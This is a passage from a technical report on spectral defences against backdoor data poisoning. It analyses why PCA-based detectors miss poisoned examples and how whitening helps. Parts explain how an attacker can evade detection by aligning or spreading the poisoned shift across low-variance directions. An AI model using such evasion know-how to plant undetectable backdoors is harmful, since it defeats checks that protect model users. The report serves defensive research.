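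In an ablation, they kept only the ten directions of greatest variance, and OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6%. So a network can rely heavily on directions with little variance, and a backdoor presumably could too.

### How good the power laws are

It is easy to fit a straight line to a log-log plot and read too much into it, as the mouse result shows. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that the original estimator was biased and reanalysed the recordings with a new one. A broken power law fitted better, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 after that. The spectrum did not fall at the well-known rate of 1/j in either range. They kept the broken power law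 in their 2025 journal article of nearly the same title.

Artificial networks have a similar problem. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) computed exponents for 260 vision models using ranks from 10 up to 90% of the dimension, and they warn that the slope is sensitive to that choice. In the spectra they plot for models with 1,000 to 1,024 dimensions, the eigenvalues stay largely flat and then drop sharply, so a power law is not a useful description.

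The training objective seems to matter too. In *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025) trained a small residual network without labels, and its spectrum followed a power law closely. When they fine-tuned it as an image classifier on two different datasets, the good fit disappeared both times. They attribute this to the classifier keeping the variance it needs for its task and suppressing the rest, which leaves a spectrum with a high part and then a steep fall. This makes the power-law results harder to apply to poison detection, since the detectors were built for classifiers. It also agrees with *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, in which Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) saw no reason in advance to expect a power law in a trained network and added a penalty during training to force one.

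*Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* gives a theory of how training changes the exponent, based on an exact solution for a two-layer linear network learning to imitate a fixed linear map. The input variances fall with exponent a, and the squared strength of the map along the same directions falls with exponent b. The hidden layer starts with the inputs' exponent, a. The network learns high-variance directions first, which temporarily steepens the hidden layer's spectrum towards an exponent of 3a + b. The exponent then settles near a + b if mainly the first layer learns, or a + b/2 if both layers do. With a = b = 1, it would rise from 1 towards 4, then fall to 2 or 1.5.

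These changes don't reach the lowest-variance directions, where the learned variance stays smaller than the initial variance and the exponent remains a. The exponent also hardly changes at any rank in the "lazy" regime, in which training barely alters the representation. Simulations of nonlinear networks showed the exponent moving from a to a + b, as predicted. The theory assumes that the inputs and the map share the same principal directions, and that the network is infinitely wide and has unlimited data, so it probably describes a tendency rather than the spectrum of any particular classifier. It predicts a spectrum that is steeper at the top than in the tail, whereas the mouse spectrum is steeper in the tail. A single exponent summarizes both spectra poorly, and the exponent near the poisoned direction's rank affects a detector most.

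### Spectra within one class

The vision studies pool images from all classes, but a poison detector works on one class at a time, and the two spectra could differ greatly. A pooled covariance is the average covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means. With ten classes, the means add variance in at most nine directions, which in a good classifier are likely to be among those with the most variance. This added variance is absent when the defender looks at one class. A power-law fit that starts at rank 10 or 11 mostly avoids these directions for a ten-class dataset, but the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can add variance in up to 999 directions, nearly the whole range of many fits.

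The clean runs of Tran and colleagues give limited evidence about the spectrum within a class. Squaring their singular values shows that the top direction had 1.14 times the variance of the next one among clean birds, and 1.30 times among clean cats. Under a 1/j law, the ratio would be 2. The observed ratios correspond to exponents of about 0.2 and 0.4, so the top of the spectrum was fairly flat in both classes. However, we can't infer the fiftieth eigenvalue from the top two. The pixel attacks of Hayase and colleagues establish that the variances within a class are unequal, but not the shape of the spectrum.

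A measurement of the full spectrum of a single clean class in a trained classifier is still missing. It should be centred on that class's own mean, use enough examples to estimate the tail, and state the range of ranks. Until such a measurement exists, an exponent of 1 within a class is a convenient assumption. The arguments below rely only on the variances being very unequal and closely spaced, but the numbers depend on the exponent.

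### How the poison ranks in the population

Suppose first that the defender has unlimited data. If the poisoned and clean groups have the same covariance Σ, the poison adds a term θuu', where u is the unit vector along Δ and θ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² is the added variance. An eigenvector v of the mixture with eigenvalue x then satisfies

Σv + θu(u'v) = xv.

Moving Σv to the right and solving for v gives v = θ(u'v)(xI−Σ)⁻¹u. Multiplying both sides by u' and cancelling u'v leaves an equation for x alone:

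1 = θ Σ uᵢ²/(x−λᵢ).

The sum runs over the clean eigenvalues λᵢ, and uᵢ is the component of u along the ith clean eigenvector. Between two neighbouring clean eigenvalues, the right side falls from plus infinity to minus infinity. If u has a nonzero component along every eigenvector, the equation has exactly one solution in each gap and one above the largest clean eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue can rise past the next larger clean one. The rises add up to θ, and when the poison is weak, λᵢ rises by about θuᵢ². Weak poison therefore changes the whole spectrum slightly without creating any eigenvalue that a defender could identify as the poison's.

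If u lies exactly along one clean eigenvector, only that eigenvalue changes. It rises by the full θ and can overtake others. In terms of the whitened separation ρ, which is the distance between the group means in clean standard deviations, the poison multiplies the variance in that direction by

m = 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ².

Suppose the clean variances are λⱼ = j^(−a) and poisoning multiplies the variance of the r-th ranked direction by m. That direction then moves up to about rank r/m^(1/a), so it reaches the top only if m is greater than r^a. When a = 1, the variance of a direction at rank 50 must grow by more than a factor of 50 to reach the top, regardless of the number of examples.

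Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones, so the poison share ε is 2.44%. The representations have 100 dimensions, the clean variances are λⱼ = 1/j, and the poisoned group has the same covariance. The mean shift Δ lies along the 50th direction, where the clean variance is 0.02, and ρ is 5. This separation is large enough that the two groups would barely overlap along that direction.

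The length of Δ is 5 × √0.02 ≈ 0.71, so θ is 0.0238 × 0.5 = 0.0119. The variance along the poisoned direction rises from 0.02 to 0.0319, a factor of about 1.6. This lies between the 31st clean variance, 0.0323, and the 32nd, 0.0313, so the poisoned direction moves from rank 50 to rank 32 by variance. It would rank first only if ρ exceeded 45.

An attacker could hide the shift even better by spreading it out. Suppose Δ has the same length but equal components along all 100 directions. The whitened separation is then almost unchanged, at 5.02. The top eigenvalue rises from 1 to 1.00012, and no eigenvalue rises by more than about 0.0002. Even with unlimited data, no eigenvector of this mixture would be the poisoned direction.

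### How sampling blurs the ranking

In the simpler case, with Δ along the 50th direction, a defender with unlimited data could at least examine the 32nd component, but a real defender has only 5,125 examples. Two directions that are uncorrelated in the population still have some correlation in a sample of n examples. If their variances are x and λᵢ, their sample covariance has a standard deviation of about √(xλᵢ/n). The sample eigenvectors stay close to the true directions when this is small compared with the gap x−λᵢ, but they mix the two directions when it is as large as the gap.

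In the example, the sample covariance between the poisoned direction and the 31st natural direction has a standard deviation of about 0.00045, which is larger than the 0.00036 gap between their variances.

Bai and Yao's condition for a distant spike adds up such effects over all the neighbours. With the actual clean eigenvalues, a direction with variance x separates from the others in the sample, or is resolved, only if

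(1/n) Σ λᵢ²/(x−λᵢ)² < 1.

For the poisoned direction in the example, the left side is about 2.4, mostly from the 31st and 32nd natural directions, so the poisoned direction is not resolved. It is instead spread over several sample components around rank 32, mixed with natural variation. At the same poison share, the defender would need about 2.4 times as many examples, roughly 12,000, to resolve it.

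The poisoned direction is hidden because clean directions crowd it, not because its signal is weak. If all 100 clean directions had variance 0.02, the equal-variance threshold at this sample size would be 0.0228, and the poisoned direction, at 0.0319, would be well above it.

### How many directions a sample can resolve

Bai and Yao's condition also gives a rule of thumb for power-law spectra. The rule is this report's own estimate, not a published theorem.

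Take λⱼ = j^(−a). Near rank r, neighbouring eigenvalues are about aλᵣ/r apart. The most favourable place for a gap in the sample spectrum is halfway between two of them. From there, the kth neighbour on either side is at a distance of about (k−½)aλᵣ/r, so it contributes (r/a)²/(k−½)² to the sum. The terms 1/(k−½)² add up to π²/2 on each side and π² in total. The condition becomes

π²r²/(a²n) < 1, or r < a√n/π.

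Only about the first a√n/π natural eigenvalues appear separately in the sample, and the rest merge into a continuous bulk. This count grows with the square root of the number of examples, so resolving twice as many directions takes four times the data.

Evaluating the full sum, without the approximation of equal spacing, gives nearly the same counts. The table uses 5,000 examples in 500 dimensions.

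| Exponent a | Estimate a√n/π | Count from the full sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 33.8 | 33 |

For the running example, the estimate is 22.8 and the full sum gives 22. The poisoned direction, at rank 32, is well past the limit.

A steeper spectrum has more resolved directions because neighbouring variances are further apart, but the same gain in variance also lifts the poison fewer ranks. Where the exponent changes with rank, as in the mouse data, the local value applies. A flat stretch like those in Arputharaj and colleagues' plots has an exponent near zero, so its directions hardly separate. This may not hurt the defender, because a poisoned direction in a flat stretch at the top of the spectrum needs only a modest gain in variance to rise above all the others. A direction beyond the sharp drop would need a gain large enough to make up the whole drop.

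Even a resolved direction can be estimated poorly, because the overlap between the sample eigenvector and the true direction starts from zero at the limit. The squared overlap is roughly one minus the left side of the condition. A squared overlap of one half therefore needs a rank below about a√(n/2)/π, which is 16 in the example, and a squared overlap of 0.9 needs a rank of about 7 or less.

The estimate does not include the number of dimensions because, for exponents above one half, the far tail adds little to the sum. With 1,000 dimensions instead of 100, the left side of the condition for the poisoned direction would still be about 2.4, although the aspect ratio γ would be ten times larger. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, reach a similar conclusion for a different problem. They prove that the number of examples kernel ridge regression needs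 on such data depends on an effective dimension rather than the full one.

### Why a pure power law strains the limit theory

Bai and Yao's theorem assumes that the clean eigenvalues converge to a fixed base spectrum H as the dimension grows. It is hard to make a power law meet this condition, and the answer depends on the method used.

One option is to keep λⱼ = j^(−a) fixed and let the dimension grow. The new directions have ever smaller variances, so the share of eigenvalues above any positive level tends to zero, and H puts all its weight at zero. Every natural direction then counts as a spike, the number of spikes grows without bound, and ψ(ℓ) = ℓ, with a slope of 1. This limit implies that the sample resolves every direction.

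Alternatively, we can multiply all the variances by d^a, where d is the number of dimensions, so that the smallest stays at 1. The eigenvalues now settle into a spread-out distribution, but it covers every value from 1 upwards, so any poisoned direction with a variance above 1 lies inside it and doesn't count as a spike. The largest eigenvalue, d^a, also grows without bound, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

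Everything is therefore resolved in one limit and nothing in the other, although the data differ only by a change of units. At a finite sample size, the top of the spectrum is resolved and the tail is blurred. The version of ψ that sums over the actual clean eigenvalues avoids choosing between the limits. The estimate a√n/π relies on this version, which is then an approximation that no theorem justifies. Similar choices arise in other problems with power-law data. *Learning between the peaks* (2026), also on kernel regression, divides the variances by a factor that depends on the dimension and treats exponents up to 1 separately from larger ones. An exponent of 1 is a natural dividing line because the total variance diverges for exponents up to 1 and converges for larger ones.

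### What the PCA defence does with the example

In the running example, the top sample component is almost exactly the first natural direction, which has variance 1. The poisoned and clean groups have the same distribution along it. The PCA defence removes 188 examples, of which fewer than five on average are poisoned. At least 120 of the 125 poisoned examples typically remain for retraining.

Using more components does not help much if the defender simply adds up the squared projections. Over all 100 components, a clean example's score has a standard deviation of about 1.8, nearly all from the first few directions. The shift raises a poisoned example's score by only about 0.5 on average. Removing the 188 examples with the highest scores would catch about six poisoned examples instead of five.

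The next table shows a hypothetical stronger attack in the same setting. The last numerical column is the left side of the resolution condition, which must be below 1.

| Whitened separation ρ | Variance along Δ | Rank in the mixture | Resolution sum | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 32 | 2.37 | no |
| 10 | 0.068 | 15 | 1.16 | no |
| 12 | 0.089 | 12 | 0.38 | yes |
| 20 | 0.210 | 5 | 0.09 | yes |
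| 50 | 1.210 | 1 | 0.005 | yes |

The row for ρ = 10 shows that whether a direction is resolved depends on more than its rank. Rank 15 is within the estimated limit of 22.8, but the poisoned variance of 0.0676 happens to be very close to a natural variance of 0.0667, so the sample mixes the two directions. With a slightly stronger or weaker attack, the poisoned variance would fall in the middle of a gap between natural variances, and the direction would be resolved.

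Between ρ = 12 and ρ = 45, one sample principal component usually points largely along the poisoned direction, but it is not the first. A defender would have to pick it out from natural components that look just as prominent. Its variance doesn't help, because an eigenvalue of 0.21 is ordinary in a spectrum that runs from 1 to 0.01. It is unusual for this direction, which had a variance of 0.02 before the attack. A defender who knew the clean covariance could make that comparison in every direction at once by whitening the data.

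## Whitening when the clean covariance is known

This section assumes that the defender knows the clean covariance Σ exactly. No real defender does, but this case has simple formulas and separates the benefit of whitening from the loss caused by estimating Σ.

Whitening by Σ^(−1/2) turns the mixture covariance Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ' into

I + ε(1−ε)ww', where w = Σ^(−1/2)Δ.

The clean part is now the identity matrix, and the whitened mean shift w has length ρ. The covariance therefore has a single spike,

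ℓ = 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²,

and the equal-variance theory applies. The poison produces a sample eigenvalue above the bulk when

ε(1−ε)ρ² > √γ.

For a given ρ, the condition no longer depends on how steeply the clean variances fall or which clean directions Δ lies along. Spreading the shift over many directions helps an attacker only if it makes ρ smaller. A spread-out shift raised every eigenvalue slightly in the original coordinates, but after whitening, all the added variance goes into one eigenvalue.

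The formula still assumes that the poisoned group has covariance Σ. If its covariance is Σp instead, the covariance of the whitened mixture gains the term ε(Σ^(−1/2)ΣpΣ^(−1/2) − I). This term can be large even when ε is small, because the poisoned examples may vary a lot in a direction where clean examples hardly vary. It would then add its own spikes, which might help a detector.

### The running example after whitening

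The running example has 5,000 clean and 125 poisoned examples in 100 dimensions, with clean variances 1/j and a shift of ρ = 5 along the 50th direction. The aspect ratio γ is about 0.0195, so a spike must exceed 1.14 to produce a sample eigenvalue above the bulk, which ends at 1.30. The poison's spike is 1 + 0.0238 × 25 = 1.59, and its sample eigenvalue is near 1.65. Before whitening, the poisoned direction ranked 32nd by variance, and the sample eigenvectors did not isolate it. After whitening, it ranks first, and its squared overlap with the top sample eigenvector is about 0.91.

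The two groups are about 4.8 standard deviations apart along that component. If both are Gaussian, removing the 188 highest-scoring examples takes out about 123 of the 125 poisoned ones. The PCA defence without whitening removed fewer than five.

The next table gives the whitened results for other separations, whatever the direction of Δ.

| Whitened separation ρ | Spike | Limit of top sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
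|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.30 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.30 (just above the edge) | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 0.99 |

The smallest detectable separation is about 2.4. Without whitening, a shift along the 50th direction had to exceed 45 to reach the top component. In general, the smallest detectable separation ρ is γ^(1/4)/√(ε(1−ε)), so halving it at a fixed poison share takes 16 times as many examples.

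Whitening also improves the separability guarantee of Tran and colleagues, because it makes the largest clean variance 1 in every case. For a shift along the 50th direction, the guarantee requires a ρ of about 16 in the whitened data, compared with about 111 in the original data.

### Leeb and Romanov's model

*Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* (Leeb and Romanov, 2018) gives the most complete analysis of whitening with a known covariance. The paper is about denoising, but its model also applies to poison detection. Each observation is a signal from a subspace of fixed dimension r plus independent Gaussian noise with a known covariance. As the data dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion, the signal variances stay fixed, the noise variances stay between two positive constants, and the average noise variance converges.

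For a poisoned class, the "noise" is the ordinary variation of clean representations. The "signal" is group membership times Δ, so it is one-dimensional, with variance ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². The theory doesn't require the signal to be Gaussian or independent across examples, so it also covers an attacker who plants exactly 125 examples.

After whitening, their formulas for the top eigenvalue and its overlap are the usual equal-variance ones. Their new result concerns what happens when one takes the whitened component, multiplies it by Σ^(1/2) to return to the original coordinates, and rescales it to length one. If c² is the squared overlap in whitened coordinates, the squared overlap in the original coordinates tends to

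c² / (c² + (1−c²)μτ).

Here μ is the average noise variance, and τ is u'Σ⁻¹u, where u is the true direction. The errors in the whitened component point in random directions, and multiplying by Σ^(1/2) enlarges the parts of those errors that lie in high-variance directions. In the running example μ is 0.052 and τ is 50, so the squared overlap falls from 0.91 to about 0.81. A poison detector can avoid this loss by scoring examples in whitened coordinates.

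### The average gain and Jensen's inequality

Whitening shrinks some directions and stretches others, so whether it strengthens a signal depends on the signal's direction. Leeb and Romanov therefore consider "generic" signals, whose directions are uniformly random but perpendicular to one another. A random direction has roughly equal squared components along all the noise eigenvectors, so τ tends to the average of 1/λⱼ over the noise variances λⱼ.

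They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the largest eigenvalue of the signal's sample covariance divided by the largest eigenvalue of the noise's. For generic signals, they prove that whitening multiplies this ratio by at least

φ = (average of λⱼ) × (average of 1/λⱼ).

The proof compares the numerator and the denominator separately. Whitening multiplies the variance of a generic signal by the average of 1/λⱼ. In a sample of whitened noise, the direction with the most variance is random, so returning to the original coordinates multiplies the variance in that direction by about the average of λⱼ. The largest noise eigenvalue is therefore larger in the original data than in the whitened data by at least this factor.

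φ is never below 1, by Jensen's inequality. The function 1/x is convex, so the average of 1/λⱼ is at least one divided by the average of λⱼ, with equality only if all the variances are equal. For example, if two directions have variances 1.9 and 0.1, the variances average 1, but their inverses, about 0.53 and 10, average about 5.3. Whitening roughly halves the signal's variance in the first direction but multiplies it by ten in the second.

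For λⱼ = 1/j in 100 dimensions, the average variance is 0.052 and the average inverse is 50.5, so φ is about 2.6. Averaged over directions, the whitened signal variance is therefore about 2.6 times what it would be if the same total noise variance were spread equally. The gain depends heavily on the exponent. It is only 1.2 for λⱼ = j^(−0.5), but 55 for λⱼ = j^(−2).

In this case, the guarantee of 2.6 greatly understates the benefit of whitening over ordinary PCA. The top clean direction has variance 1, about 19 times the average, and in ordinary PCA the signal has to stand out against that direction. Whitening multiplies a generic signal's variance by 50.5 but raises the largest noise eigenvalue only from about 1.0 to 1.3, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises about 39-fold.

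### Better principal components

Leeb and Romanov also prove that whitening improves the estimate of the direction, which doesn't follow from a higher signal-to-noise ratio alone. They assume generic signals and a noise covariance with finitely many distinct eigenvalues, each with a fixed share of the dimensions. The ordinary principal component's squared overlap with the true direction is then at most R(φ) times that of the component obtained by whitening and returning to the original coordinates. R(1) = 1, and R falls as φ rises. The proof uses an earlier result that, for a given average noise variance, PCA does best when the noise is equal everywhere.

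They prove a similar inequality for the examples' projections onto the component, which is closer to what a poison detector needs. Whitening makes these projections correlate more strongly with the true signal values, which in this setting indicate group membership.

The spread-out version of the running example, in which Δ has equal components along all 100 clean directions, behaves like a generic signal. The bound limits ordinary PCA to a squared overlap of 0.58 with Δ, while whitening and then returning to the original coordinates gives 0.81. Ordinary PCA does far worse than its bound because its top component is almost exactly the first clean direction, which has a squared overlap of 0.01 with Δ.

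Their last theorem about components does not need random directions. It assumes that the noise covariance is diagonal and that no coordinate of u is larger than a constant divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so that the signal is not concentrated in a few coordinates. For a signal with one dimension and variance θ, the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is then at most

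Kγμ(1/θ + λ₁/θ²),

where λ₁ is the largest noise variance and K depends only on the constant in the assumption. This matches the minimax rate that Zhang, Cai and Wu had established in 2018, which means that no method can have a worst-case error smaller by more than a constant factor. For signals with more dimensions, Leeb and Romanov need the extra condition that the signal directions remain perpendicular after whitening. The spread-out attack satisfies the coordinate assumption easily. The attack along a single clean direction does not, although the formulas for its whitened eigenvalue and overlap still hold.

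All these results assume Gaussian noise. In Leeb and Romanov's simulations, the predicted overlaps were as accurate as for Gaussian noise when the noise took only the values −1 and 1 (before scaling) or came from a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values common, the predictions failed, and the average error in the predicted cosine rose from 0.26 with 1,000 examples to 0.59 with 8,000. The formulas may therefore not apply to clean representations with extreme values.

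### Whether whitening is the best rescaling

Leeb and Romanov left open whether another transformation could estimate the direction better than whitening does. Hong, Fessler and Balzano (2018), in *Optimally Weighted PCA for High-Dimensional Heteroscedastic Data*, had already found that whitening is suboptimal in a related model, where the noise variance η² differs between examples instead of between directions. Whitening weights each example by 1/η², but the best weight is 1/(η²(θ+η²)), where θ is again the signal variance. The best weight reduces the influence of the noisiest examples more than whitening does, but the difference nearly disappears when the signal is much stronger than the noise.

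*Matrix Denoising with Doubly Heteroscedastic Noise* (Zhang and Mondelli, 2024) showed that whitening is also not optimal when the noise variance differs between directions. For a random signal direction, whitening detects a signal of variance θ when θ times the average of 1/λⱼ exceeds √γ. The condition for their method replaces that average with the square root of the average of 1/λⱼ², which is larger unless all the variances are equal. For λⱼ = 1/j in 100 dimensions, it is 58.2 instead of 50.5, so their method could detect a mean shift about 7% shorter than whitening could.

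Zhang and Mondelli's method improves on whitening by assuming that the signal's direction is random in the original coordinates. Such a direction has components of similar size along all of those coordinates, so after whitening it lies mostly in the directions where the noise was small. Their method gives those directions more weight, while whitening treats all directions as equally likely to contain the signal. In their simulations, with 4,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the method clearly beat whitening on weak signals, and the two became similar as the signal grew.

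A 7% gain would probably not help a poison detector much, and it relies on Δ being random. In practice, the attack and the network's training determine the direction of Δ, so it isn't random. Zhang and Mondelli also prove that no method can detect weaker signals, but their proof assumes Gaussian signal values. Group membership takes only two values, so the proof doesn't rule out a better poison detector.

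### When whitening loses

Whitening can also make detection worse. In the running example with ρ = 2, suppose that Δ lies along the clean direction with the most variance. In the original data, the poison raises the variance along Δ from 1 to 1.095, while the next direction has variance 0.5. The top sample component has a squared overlap of more than 0.99 with Δ, but this is luck, because it would have pointed there without any poison. After whitening, the spike of 1.095 is below the threshold of 1.14, so its eigenvalue does not separate from the bulk and the squared overlap tends to zero.

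The loss is modest here because two groups only two standard deviations apart overlap heavily. Removing the 188 highest-scoring examples along the correct direction catches about 50 of the 125 poisoned ones, while removing the same number at random catches about five. Five is also the theoretical limit for whitened PCA at this separation.

The loss can be much larger in more dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions instead of 100 and the same clean variances 1/j, the extra directions have so little variance that they barely affect ordinary PCA, but whitening gives each of them variance 1. The tenfold increase in the aspect ratio raises the smallest detectable ρ from 2.4 to 4.3. If Δ again lies along the top clean direction, with ρ = 4, ordinary PCA catches about 116 of the 125 poisoned examples, while ρ is below the threshold for whitened PCA. Even for the original attack along the 50th direction,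 with ρ = 5, the squared overlap after whitening falls from 0.91 to 0.34. Keeping every low-variance direction can therefore greatly weaken detection if few of them contain any of the shift.

Ordinary PCA has this advantage only when Δ is close to the top direction. If Δ lay along the second clean direction, the first component would miss it unless ρ exceeded about 6.5. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* gives a construction in which ordinary PCA is harmful.

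The construction in that 2022 paper puts every poisoned example at one point close to the clean centre along the top component. Filtering on that component then removes only clean examples, so the poisoned fraction rises.

### Finding the direction and separating the examples

A detector has to find a useful direction and then tell poisoned examples from clean ones along it. Whitening changes the search for a direction, but it can't make the two groups more distinct, because it is invertible and so neither adds nor removes information.

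Chen and Zhang (2021) show in *Optimal Clustering in Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Models* that, for Gaussian groups with a shared covariance Σ, how well any method can separate individual examples depends on ρ. Even if a classifier knows both means and Σ, its error falls no faster than roughly exp(−ρ²/8) as ρ grows, and the error cannot tend to zero if ρ stays bounded. For two equally common groups, the best possible error rate is about 16% at ρ = 2 and 0.6% at ρ = 5. Whitening the data does not change these limits.

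The best classifier, however, projects the examples onto Σ⁻¹Δ rather than Δ, giving less weight to directions where clean examples vary a lot. The two projections agree when Δ lies along a clean eigenvector, but they can differ greatly otherwise. In the spread-out attack, the groups are 3.1 standard deviations apart along Δ and 5.0 along Σ⁻¹Δ. So even if ordinary PCA found Δ exactly, its scores would separate the examples less well than scores along Σ⁻¹Δ.

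Whitened PCA makes this correction automatically. Projecting a whitened example Σ^(−1/2)x onto the whitened shift Σ^(−1/2)Δ gives x'Σ⁻¹Δ, the score the best classifier uses. The top whitened component only approximates the direction of the whitened shift. Replacing Σ with an estimate adds more noise, as Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022) point out in *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*.

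## Estimating the clean covariance for whitening

A defender can best estimate Σ from a set of examples known to be clean. Without one, the defender has only the poisoned training data, and can either use its covariance unchanged or try to estimate what that covariance would have been without the poison.

### Trusted clean examples

Suppose a defender has a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the target label that have been checked by hand. The defender computes the covariance S₂ of these examples and uses it to whiten the suspect training examples, whose covariance is S₁. The covariance of the whitened data has the same eigenvalues as S₂⁻¹S₁, which statisticians call a Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is spiked if the two populations have the same covariance except in a few directions. Poisoning is such a case, because the trusted population has covariance Σ and the suspect one has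 covariance Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ'.

Applying the same invertible linear map to both samples does not change the eigenvalues of S₂⁻¹S₁. We can therefore choose coordinates in which Σ is the identity, so a power-law spectrum does no harm even when the defender whitens with an estimate. Estimating does add noise, which depends on two aspect ratios, c (the number of dimensions divided by the number of suspect examples) and y (the number of dimensions divided by the number of trusted examples).

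Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, proved that a spike above 1 produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk when it exceeds

g(1 + √(c + y − cy)), where g = 1/(1−y).

S₂ has an inverse only if there are more trusted examples than dimensions, so y must be below 1. The upper edge of the bulk is the square of the threshold. A spike ℓ above the threshold has an eigenvalue that tends to gℓ(ℓ−1+c)/(ℓ−g). As the trusted sample grows, y tends to zero and both formulas reduce to the equal-variance ones. The theorem does not require Gaussian data, but like Bai and Yao's, it assumes that the spiked coordinates are independent of the rest.

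The theorem covers only eigenvalues. Gavish and colleagues found the same threshold for Gaussian noise and added formulas for the singular vectors. One gives the correlation between the examples' scores on the top component and their true signal values. In a poisoned class, the signal value is group membership, so the formula also gives the distance between the two groups along that component.

The table shows these results for the running example, where the separation ρ is 5 and the spike is 1.59. The last column shows how many of the 125 poisoned examples are among the 188 with the highest scores.

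| Trusted examples | Spike needed | Smallest detectable ρ | Distance between groups (standard deviations) | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1.14 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 123 |
| 5,000 | 1.22 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 121 |
| 2,000 | 1.33 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 64 |
| 500 | 1.83 | 5.9 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 3.43 | 10.1 | 0 | 5 |

CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images per class, so the fourth row is a realistic case. In that row, the poison's eigenvalue is 2.25, just above the edge of the bulk at 2.23, but the detector still misses half the poison. With fewer than about 760 trusted examples, the eigenvalue does not leave the bulk.

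Small trusted samples do so badly because whitening divides by the eigenvalues of their covariance, and the smallest of these are too low. With 200 examples in 100 dimensions, some direction with a true variance of 1 will have a sample variance of about 0.09, so whitening will inflate the suspect data's variance in that direction almost twelvefold. Collecting more suspect examples barely helps, since even an unlimited number would lower the threshold from 3.43 to 1/(1−√y), or 3.41.

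Whitening with a covariance estimated from 200 trusted examples is still much better than not whitening. A shift along the 50th clean direction had to exceed 45 standard deviations to reach the top component of the original data, but only 10 after this whitening.

Gavish and colleagues were mainly interested in denoising. Their method whitens the data, shrinks each singular value by an amount they derived to minimise the squared error, and then undoes the whitening. The best amount of shrinkage is larger when the trusted sample is small. Shrinkage is of little use to a detector that scores examples along one component, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

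Their comparison with a method that does not whiten is more relevant. When y is close to 1, whitening by an estimate can give a larger error than not whitening. The break-even value of y rises as the noise variances become more unequal, so a rougher estimate is good enough for the data where whitening matters most. In one test the largest noise variance was 50,000 times the smallest, and whitening gave the smaller error at every value of y they tried, up to 0.95.

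The limits are less reliable in small samples. Wang and Yao simulated data with three signals, all above the threshold, and counted the eigenvalues above the bulk. With 50 dimensions, 100 noise-only examples and 250 suspect ones, they got the right count in 38% of runs for one type of noise and 51% for another. Most of the errors were missed signals. With five times as many dimensions and examples, the count was right in 94% and 97% of runs.

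The theory also leaves out a possible mismatch between the trusted images and the clean training images. Wang and Yao had in mind equipment that can record pure noise in a laboratory, where the noise has the same distribution as in the field. But a network probably represents images it trained on somewhat differently from new images, because training fits the training images more closely. If the trusted images were not in the training set, some of the difference between S₁ and S₂ will have nothing to do with poison, and the detector may pick up that difference instead of the poison.

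### Whitening by the poisoned data's own covariance

Hayase and colleagues assume that the defender has no trusted examples from which to estimate the clean covariance Σ. Whitening by the covariance of the poisoned class itself, M = Σ + ε(1−ε)ΔΔ', leaves no top component to find, as in the two-dimensional example.

It also moves the poison closer to the clean data. Multiplying M by Σ⁻¹Δ gives

MΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ + ε(1−ε)Δ(Δ'Σ⁻¹Δ) = (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²)Δ,

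so M⁻¹Δ is Σ⁻¹Δ divided by 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ². The squared distance between the group means after whitening is therefore

Δ'M⁻¹Δ = ρ² / (1 + ε(1−ε)ρ²).

In the running example, the squared distance falls from 25 to 15.7, so the distance falls from 5 to about 4. The squared distance stays below 1/(ε(1−ε)), which is 42 in this case, however far away the attacker puts the poison. Statisticians use the term masking for this effect, in which outliers inflate the estimate of spread and so look less extreme.

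Whitening by M shrinks both the distance between the groups and the clean group's spread along the poisoned direction, so the groups remain as separable as before. The main problem is finding that direction. If the defender whitens a sample by its own covariance, all the sample eigenvalues equal 1, and rounding error determines the top component. A random direction in 100 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with the poisoned one, and the groups are then only 0.4 apart along it.

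Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, turn this into a formal counterexample. (The paper also goes by the title *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*.) The clean data have mean zero and variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is only δσ². All the poisoned examples lie at a single point, at distance a along u. The whitened separation is a/(σ√δ), so a small enough δ makes it as large as one likes. (The paper's printed bound on δ leaves out σ, apparently by mistake.)

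This is the earlier construction in which ordinary PCA removes only clean examples. Whitening by the mixture's own covariance fails in the same way, because the top component is then random and, in high dimensions, nearly perpendicular to u. In the running example, removing 188 clean examples and no poison would raise the poison share from 2.44% to 2.53%.

When Hayase and colleagues replaced their robust estimate with the ordinary covariance in experiments on real data, the defence still caught some of the poison in most runs, but never more than the robust version did.

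Even after whitening by M, the poison affects the fourth moments. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3, whereas a mixture with the same variance and a small distant group has a larger one. Robust covariance estimators use this difference.

### How the robust filter works

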